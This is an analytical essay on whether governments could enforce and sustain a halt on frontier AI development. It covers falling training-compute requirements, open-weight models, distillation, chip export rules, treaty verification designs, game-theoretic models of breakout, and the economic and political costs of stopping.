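The best-known early estimate of r, from 2024, was about 3. Later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 with data and model size held constant.

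| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's high estimate | 1.1 |

An Nvidia H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 of them for 90 days, and a run of 10^24 takes about 320. At the price Scher and colleagues used in their treaty draft, the chips cost about $1 billion for the larger run and $10 million for the smaller one. Thousands of companies and many universities could afford $10 million. The smaller run would also fall within the treaty draft's upper limit, unless governments lowered that limit.

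If the leaders instead continued for those two years, and their runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, they would reach about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP per run. The newcomer with 320 chips would have a model two years out of date.

A newcomer needs more than the money for a final training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments, and that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A newcomer also needs people who know how to do the work. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that few researchers can advance the frontier now, though AI models that can do research would make that shortage less of a barrier.

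The evidence for the estimates of r is weak. Researchers often do not know how much compute went into a model, and benchmarks become too easy before they can track progress for long. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives rates from 2 to 400, with a median of 10, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". The estimates also measure different things. The MIRI figure includes gains from better training data, whereas Gundlach holds the amount of data constant. The broader figures are more relevant to a halt, since someone evading it could use better data as well as better algorithms. But they also include savings that a follower gets by learning from a stronger model, and those savings may not continue once the leaders stop.

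### Models anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify these models without having to train them.

The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models' scores on 3 December 2026 and measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached them. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

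The June order against Anthropic shows how little time that leaves governments. Less than five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than the restricted Claude Fable 5 on the index that Raschka used. Kimi may not be as dangerous, because the index measures general ability rather than hacking, which was the government's main worry. But an export order cannot stop people abroad from using a model they have already downloaded.

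Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the private results are probably the better guide. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that leading companies use internally.

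Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest open-weight models, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. Estimates for particular abilities can go out of date quickly. In May 2026, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

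An open-weight model threatens a halt only if it can do serious AI research, or if someone can cheaply modify it to do so. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who watched large data centres could stop people from training such a model, but would miss most of the people using it. Eventually, even a home computer may be able to run a model that capable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

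Companies still choose whether to publish their models, and some change their minds. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success. Governments could forbid publishing models above some level of ability long before they agreed to a halt. That would keep later models from spreading this way, but governments could not recall the models already published.

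### Distillation and theft

A company can also learn from a closed model by collecting its answers and training its own model on them, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

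Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a company come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so distillation would narrow that gap without closing it.

Distillation works best for narrow skills. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the smallest still scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. On a PhD-level science test, it scored 33.8%, compared with R1's 71.5%. A company that wants a model to reason well across many tasks probably still has to let it learn by trial and error, which takes additional compute.

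Distillation is hard to prevent while a model is on sale, because it needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A leading company could keep its strongest models for itself or sell them only to selected customers, but it would lose sales, which gives a company in a race a reason not to do so.

Theft gives an actor the whole model instead of an imitation. Barnett reports that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also create many copies during training, because they spread a model over many chips and save versions as they go. An outsider might steal a copy, and an insider could do so more easily.

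Once other governments know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, even if nobody has stolen one. A halt agreed before anyone builds such a model has to cover those who could train one, but a later halt has to cover everyone who might have a copy and a few chips to run it on.

### Rented chips

Export controls have limited the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, but these companies can also rent chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, said that a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant"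 compute to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent company there. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, but it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, one of the closest followers depends heavily on hardware that the United States can restrict. China cannot easily replace that hardware yet. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

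The rule lets American companies go on as fast as before, so it is not a step towards a halt. It gives data centre operators a reason to find out who their customers are and how much compute they use, which anyone enforcing a halt would also want to know. But it also gives China more reason to make its own chips, and Epoch AI thinks China's chances of catching up in chip production grow over time. A halt in ten years might then have to work without this American leverage.

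The rule does not reach smuggled chips. Barnett notes that most AI chips are still in relatively few large data centres, but that the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Even if the big sites kept 99% of the world's chips, the remaining 1% could be enough for a dangerous training run once the total was large enough and training efficient enough. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, one of several suppliers, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, whereas the cheaper run in the example above needs 320.

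### Would the followers slow down too?

Everything so far assumes that followers would keep improving at the same speed after the leaders stopped. They might slow down, because much of their work depends on having leaders to follow.

The usual figures for the lag cannot settle this. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Raschka's figure of 93 days measures only the first. A follower who is three months behind by that measure could need much longer than three months to reach the leader's current level without help.

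Followers can distill the models of a leading lab that keeps advancing, and its success shows them that an approach works and is worth paying for. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, some with several times less compute. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how open models approached GPT-4's level before OpenAI moved ahead again with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. DeepSeek matched GPT-4o in December 2024. The labs with the most compute also made many of the main discoveries. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the rules for scaling them up and the first reasoning models.

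Efficiency gains may also depend on the leaders' training runs continuing to grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured gains come from a few inventions that help large training runs more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, for example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If training runs stopped growing, this source of progress would stop. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

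DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. It trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1, so a lab short of compute can find its own ways to use much less of it. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* says that the most important of DeepSeek's innovations work best at scale.

The argument that followers would slow down is much stronger once they reach the frozen frontier than before. To reach it, they could keep learning from the leaders even if the leaders built nothing new. Companies could still sell access to their pre-halt models, so followers could go on distilling them. Many of the methods are public, and researchers who know the rest can change employers. But distillation does not take a follower beyond the model it copies. To go further, a follower would need its own discoveries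 and compute, which is where followers are weakest today.

A halt by the leading developers would therefore probably leave a growing number of others close to the frontier, with few able to move past it quickly. AI models could change that by doing research that these developers lack the staff to do. Epoch AI doubts that this would lead to runaway progress, because new methods may need ever larger training runs to bring gains, but it does not rule out the possibility.

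How fast the compute requirement falls would also depend on what the leading companies share after stopping. Carlsmith's warning about hidden compute assumes that whoever has it can also use the best algorithms. The leading companies could withhold those algorithms, publish no more weights and limit sales of their strongest models. If algorithmic progress then slowed from Epoch AI's tenfold a year to Gundlach's 1.6-fold, the training compute needed for a given capability would take almost ten years, instead of two, to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP.

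## How long could an agreement to halt last?

Withholding algorithms and models would slow newcomers but would not stop a government that had signed an agreement to halt from cheating. Two groups have published detailed designs that would let the United States and China check each other's compliance, and an economist has modelled how long such an agreement could last.

### The draft treaty

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China each a veto on a governing council, with a technical body below it. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are open-weight, so governments could not stop people from using them, but the lower limit could stop anyone from improving them much. Runs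 between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

The agreement depends on finding the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster below the limit would be little use for a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The rule therefore covers many clusters that they doubt anyone could reliably find. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

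At the declared sites, companies would be allowed to run existing models but not train large new ones, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart. They could measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between chips enough that the chips could run a finished model but not train a new one. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Controls built into the chips would reduce the need for inspectors on site, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good versions of these controls are two to five years away.

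Research is harder to inspect than hardware, but the draft agreement restricts it because better algorithms can reduce, sometimes suddenly, the size of the cluster that inspectors have to find. The transformer alone saved about as much compute as two years of average progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence services. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores such methods, acknowledges that this kind of work could also guide evaders.

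If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to monitor its use as well as training. Barnett writes that they could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that each chip ran only approved models.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Most of the scenario describes slowing development rather than halting it. Through the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the middle of the decade they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and AIs at that level then spend years on safety research.

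*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through the manufacturers' customer records, and move them all to data centres that both sides audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to train a military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

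Both estimates are open to doubt. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, and 1.5% of a very large stock is still many chips. The estimate of a decade also depends on how much a secret project could learn from everyone else, which could be a great deal because Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms. To limit this, the plan holds back algorithmic progress and gets most of its gains from additional chips, which a secret project cannot copy.

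### Why the time to respond shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops alone, the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

Suppose that both countries stop. The gap between them stays the same, but new chips keep arriving, and total compute doubles every six months. The follower might then attempt a breakout, a secret return to development. The later it starts, the more compute it has and the sooner it reaches the leader's frozen frontier. A breakout that begins on the first day of the pause takes 12 months, and one that begins two years later takes 5.7 months. This is the leader's response window, the time it has to notice the breakout and restart development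 before the follower overtakes it.

Whether the follower tries this depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives each country 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A breakout that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2. If inspectors discover it in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a race. With a chance p of discovery in time, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2p

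This equals 2.5 when p is about 32%, so inspectors don't need to be close to certain of catching a cheat. But they need that 32% chance within the response window. If the window halves, they must make discoveries at twice the rate, which costs twice as much in the model.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
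|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Since a race is worth 1.0, each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring. The cost exceeds that limit at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. This can happen even if neither country has cheated, and the leader's visible lead is still the same as on the first day.

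### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the date under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
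| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which weakens the temptation to cheat and raises what each country will spend on monitoring. The pause is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before any breakout could succeed, so the 31.8-month figure does not mark a breakdown of the agreement.

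None of these dates is a forecast. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and assumed the growth rate of compute. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values that the governments place on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is equally hypothetical. The model is better evidence that an agreement can stop being worth keeping if compute grows and nothing else improves.

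Whether the follower's breakout is decisive depends on what counts as losing. Gan treats being overtaken at the frozen frontier as a strategic defeat. But with the same numbers, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months. If only that milestone matters, the breakout is not decisive, however late it begins.

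A 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time is enough to deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but not one that is reckless or misjudges its odds. If such a government attempted a breakout, it would have a 68% chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to give up 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

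The threat to restart also has to be believable. In the example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Gan also tries the higher risks implied by the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk. At risks that high, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the threat would not deter the rival. The agreement holds only from month 6.1, when safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the threat believable, until month 10.4. Fear of a race gives governments a reason to sign, as in the models of racing states, but too much fear can weaken the threat that deters them from cheating.

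### Capping the chips

In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because compute grows. If governments capped chip production so that total compute stayed constant, the window would remain at 12 months or more. Sufficient monitoring would still cost no more than 0.86, and the agreement could last indefinitely.

A cap on chips alone might achieve much less than that. Better algorithms also help a secret project catch up, and Gan's model leaves out any that researchers find during the pause. Compute in the model grows fourfold a year. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, which could shrink the window almost as fast as the growth in compute does. The cap would therefore have to come with limits on research, which are the hardest part of the treaty draft to verify. For the cap itself, the draft would let its council limit yearly chip production to what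 is needed to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

Plan A, by contrast, lets compute grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out what this would mean if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

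Most of that growth comes before Plan A's own pause, which runs from 2035 to 2040. During the pause, compute grows only 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year, or between 3-fold and 32-fold in total. In Gan's example, compute has grown about ninefold by month 18.9. Judging by compute growth alone, a five-year pause might just last. However, Plan A also brings China close to the United States in compute and gives both countries the same algorithms, and in Gan's model, rivals that are more alike have less time to respond.

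The AI Futures Project proposes to address the problem with Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within easy reach of its rival. The chips would also stop working without regular "continue" messages from the other side. If one country cheated, the other would destroy its data centres.

Forethought doubts that countries could enforce a halt by threatening to destroy a cheater's data centres. If cheating took several days to detect, it could be too late to respond, and a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and robots, or the rival would soon rebuild. By then these would make up most of the physical economy, so a government that discovered cheating might prefer to race.

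Forethought would rather ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that safety researchers may find it harder to follow the reasoning of models improved this way. But this approach is easier to reverse, because governments can add chips later if needed, whereas few would destroy chips they had already paid for. A halt would need only the ban, since capabilities are not supposed to rise at all.

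Hidden chips would matter more under the ban than under Plan A in one respect, because legitimate models would stop improving and even a slow secret project would eventually pass them. Under Plan A, legitimate models keep improving for years and should stay well ahead of anything a secret project builds.

### A small risk every year

Many people who want to slow AI down still reject a permanent halt, because they expect any agreement to fail eventually. Suppose an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it survives t years is

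0.98^t

An agreement with a 2% risk of collapse each year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 50% chance of lasting about 34 and a 13% chance of lasting a century. At 1% a year, the chance of survival falls to half after 69 years, and under any fixed yearly risk it eventually approaches zero. Alexander cites what happened to nuclear agreements with Russia and Iran, and concludes that the parties should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

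The arithmetic assumes that the annual risk of collapse stays the same. If the risk started at 2% and halved every year, perhaps because inspectors gained experience and governments got used to the rules, the agreement would have a 96% chance of lasting forever. If it started at 2% and rose by one percentage point a year, the agreement's chance of survival would fall to half in about ten years. A permanent halt is therefore possible, but the agreement would have to become more stable with age. Gan's model and the improvement of algorithms both suggest that the risk would rise instead, unless the parties limit compute and research.

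A halt has to last only until researchers can make further development safe, and both designs are meant to end at that point. If the chance of collapse is a constant 2% a year, a halt has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting 30.

Nobody knows how many years it would take to make AI safe. In Plan A, the work takes about a decade because expert-level AIs do most of the research. Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone built such AIs, since the first ones might be uncontrollable or unable to solve the problem quickly. This is safer, but the agreement would have to last longer. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that a halt might have to last for decades.

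Gan's simulations estimate the benefit of a pause, though they assume the same scenario. In them, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and it falls to 27% with a shared pause of 12 months, 7% with 24 and 2.3% with 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI too. Without that assumption, a 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79%, mainly because the follower does less safety research and finishes its own development later.

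A halt that collapsed early would still have delayed frontier development, and researchers would keep what they had learned during it. But developers would resume with all the chips that had accumulated during the halt. If governments had let the stock of chips grow a hundredfold, the race could be more dangerous than it was before.

### Deciding when to resume

A temporary agreement needs some way to determine when it should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms control and environmental treaties, including the START treaty on nuclear weapons and the Paris climate agreement. None of them specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mainly set out what happens if a country wants to leave before then.

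Finke grades possible conditions for resuming AI development, including these:

| Condition | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | A main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare for the restart |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Opponents of resuming could cause some |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | It needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
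| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody has settled how much is enough |

An agreement to halt could last until development is safe. That condition reflects the risk best, but it is also the hardest to write down. Governments could ask a council of experts to judge whether it had been met, but they might weigh the dangers differently from the council or from each other. They could instead require specific results, such as a capable model that testers cannot provoke into harmful output. Finke does not consider any of these sufficient alone.

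Finke therefore recommends that governments begin the halt without settling the question. It would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far has taken about that long, so the signatories would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

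Under Finke's plan, the halt eventually ends if governments keep disagreeing. A government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the term to expire, even if AI was as dangerous as before. Scher and colleagues would instead keep restrictions in place until conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might require years of success in solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. A government that benefited from the halt could prolong it by denying that a consensus existed. Finke's plan may attract more signatories, because governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave.

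A fixed term can also reduce the temptation to cheat as its end approaches. In the last four months of Gan's example, a breakout is pointless because the leader is about to restart anyway. Governments could try to extend that effect with a series of short terms, but it would disappear if everyone expected each term to be renewed. Gan's model does not cover repeated renewals. Finke's five-year term is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. If Gan's figure were right, the parties would need cheaper monitoring or a cap on compute long before they had to agree on when to resume.

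## Can economic dependence make a halt politically impossible?

Governments that signed an agreement to halt frontier AI development would also have to accept economic losses at home. These losses grow as companies invest more, and some people who want a halt fear that within a few years no elected government could bear them.

### Paying for models that nobody has built

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), points out that companies build data centres partly to serve existing customers and partly to meet demand they expect. A halt would remove much of the expected demand, because that demand depends on stronger models.

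Share prices depend on expectations too. If a company's profits grow steadily, a standard formula for its value is

value = yearly profit / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return investors require and g is the growth rate. With r at 10% and g at 6%, the company is worth 25 times its yearly profit. If a halt cut expected growth to 2%, it would be worth 12.5 times. Shareholders would lose half their money even though the company was earning as much as before.

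Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, though not all of it on AI. The bond investor PIMCO reports that analysts expect the five biggest cloud companies to spend $870 billion in 2027.

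The Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) explains that a rising share of this money is borrowed. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion as well as the estimate in its title. Lenders don't share in the profits if AI succeeds, but they could lose money if a data centre built for future models can't find enough customers. Columbia Business School lists pension funds, property trusts and infrastructure investors among those who now hold claims on data centres. Many people therefore have a stake in the boom without having chosen to invest in AI.

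### How much growth would a halt cost?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes part of the upward revision to AI investment. Estimates of AI's overall contribution vary widely. *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that AI accounts for about a third of growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment contributed 1.3 percentage points (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026).

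Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, gets a much smaller figure. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the data centre buildout has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, the figure is 0.6%. Spending on the buildout is much larger, at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but most of the equipment is imported, and buying imports adds nothing to American output.

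Furman also used the model to estimate what would happen if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, which is far short of a recession. Economists at the University of Hawaiʻi likewise concluded that without the boom the US would be growing more slowly but would not be in recession (UH News, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026).

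The stock market may be less reassuring. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Their value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. These figures imply that the seven now make up roughly a quarter of the market. If their gains since the launch shrank to match the rest of the market's, they would lose about half their value, and the market as a whole would lose about an eighth.

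Investors have lived through falls of that size before. However, a sudden halt could cause a panic in which lenders stop lending even to sound companies. Furman also warns that his estimates come from just one model. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, is more worried, because he thinks AI largely drove the growth in both investment and consumption. But governments have often accepted losing half a point of growth for other reasons. Unless a financial crisis followed, a loss of that size would mean a hard year for the party in power, but it would not make a halt impossible.

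Some of the losses would fall on other countries. The research firm Capital Economics expects an investment pullback to hurt economies that supply the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, more than the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Losses in Taiwan matter for enforcement because the treaty draft relies on tracking chips made there.

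### What existing models would still earn

A halt on building stronger models would be far less disruptive than switching off the models people already use.

| | Halt on stronger models | Existing models switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of current models | Continue | Stop |
| Businesses that use AI | Keep what they have | Must replace it |
| Data centres | Can still serve customers, but some may be surplus | Mostly idle, unless they find other work |
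| AI companies' shares | Fall with expected growth | Fall much further |

On the first day of a halt, AI companies would keep nearly all their revenue, because it comes from models they have already built. They would also save money, because most of their compute goes to experiments, many of which a halt would make pointless or illegal. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), Anthropic has had two profitable quarters in a row while racing, so a halt might at first make it more profitable.

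Revenue after that would depend on prices and use. Even the price of a two-year-old AI ability falls 4.7-fold a year, so customers would have to use 4.7 times as much AI each year to keep revenue level. Limits on research into better algorithms would slow the fall in prices. But competitors catching up with the frozen frontier would push prices down, as would the owners of data centres meant for training, who would look for other customers.

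AI use could still grow for years. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI only lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity so far appears small. So for now, the economy depends more on building AI than on using it. Capital Economics expects the United States to avoid a recession if demand for AI services stays firm. Demand could stay firm more easily in a halt than in a crash caused by disappointed customers.

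Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how one company could stop on its own. It would end capabilities research and move the staff to safety and to products based on its existing models. If no other company followed, it would resume training. The plan protects sales and jobs, but it cannot protect a share price based on the expectation of much stronger models. Karpf notes that Anthropic, ahead of its listing, has been promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output, and current models are very unlikely to earn anything close to it.

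### Who would fight a halt?

A few wealthy companies and investors would lose the most from a halt. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, rejected a slowdown two days before Amodei published his September essay (Parekh 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Karpf believes that Amodei's fears are genuine but come second to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Once Anthropic is listed, it will also have shareholders who bought in expecting growth that a halt would prevent.

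The AI industry is already spending money on American elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes candidates who want strict AI regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who criticised OpenAI's lobbying. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. The industry is divided over regulation, but neither group was set up to campaign for a halt.

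Public opinion is more favourable to a halt. Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding that 64% of Americans want superintelligence delayed until it is safe. They also cite 2023 polls in which about 60% of respondents backed the six-month pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The 64% figure concerns superintelligence, so it doesn't show support for stopping every stronger model, or how people would answer if the question mentioned their pensions. An investor with a fortune at stake will also work harder to influence a government than a voter who tells a pollster they are worried.

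Some people have economic reasons to want less AI investment. Baker argues that the boom takes construction workers and chips away from other industries, and he reports that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. In *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Wiseman (2026) blames this on high mortgage rates. Many economists think AI spending has pushed up long-term interest rates, though Baker is unsure. A halt could therefore help builders, home buyers and manufacturers while hurting shareholders.

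Residents also object to data centres. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, when the boom was smaller than it is now. Worry about jobs may grow too. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later.

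These groups could form a coalition for restraint, but not necessarily for a halt. Someone who opposes a data centre nearby may not mind one in another state. A worker whose employer is replacing staff with today's models gains little from a halt that leaves those models running.

### How Germany agreed to give up coal power

Governments have shrunk industries with large sunk investments before. In 2020, Germany passed a law to end coal power by 2038 at the latest. A commission that included unions, industry associations, environmental groups and the coal regions had negotiated the outline. The government promised up to €40 billion to the regions and €4.35 billion to the companies running lignite plants, which burn the dirtiest kind of coal. The companies also had years to prepare, and the country had other ways to make electricity.

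An AI halt would be easier than a coal phase-out in one respect, because owners could keep using what they had built, but harder in most others. A coal plant's owner can estimate the profits lost by closing early, but nobody can say what an unbuilt AI model would have earned, so compensation would be hard to agree on. The sums are also much larger. Repaying just a tenth of one year's American data centre buildout would cost $84 billion. Germany allowed 18 years to phase out coal, whereas a government frightened of the next generation of models might want to stop within weeks.

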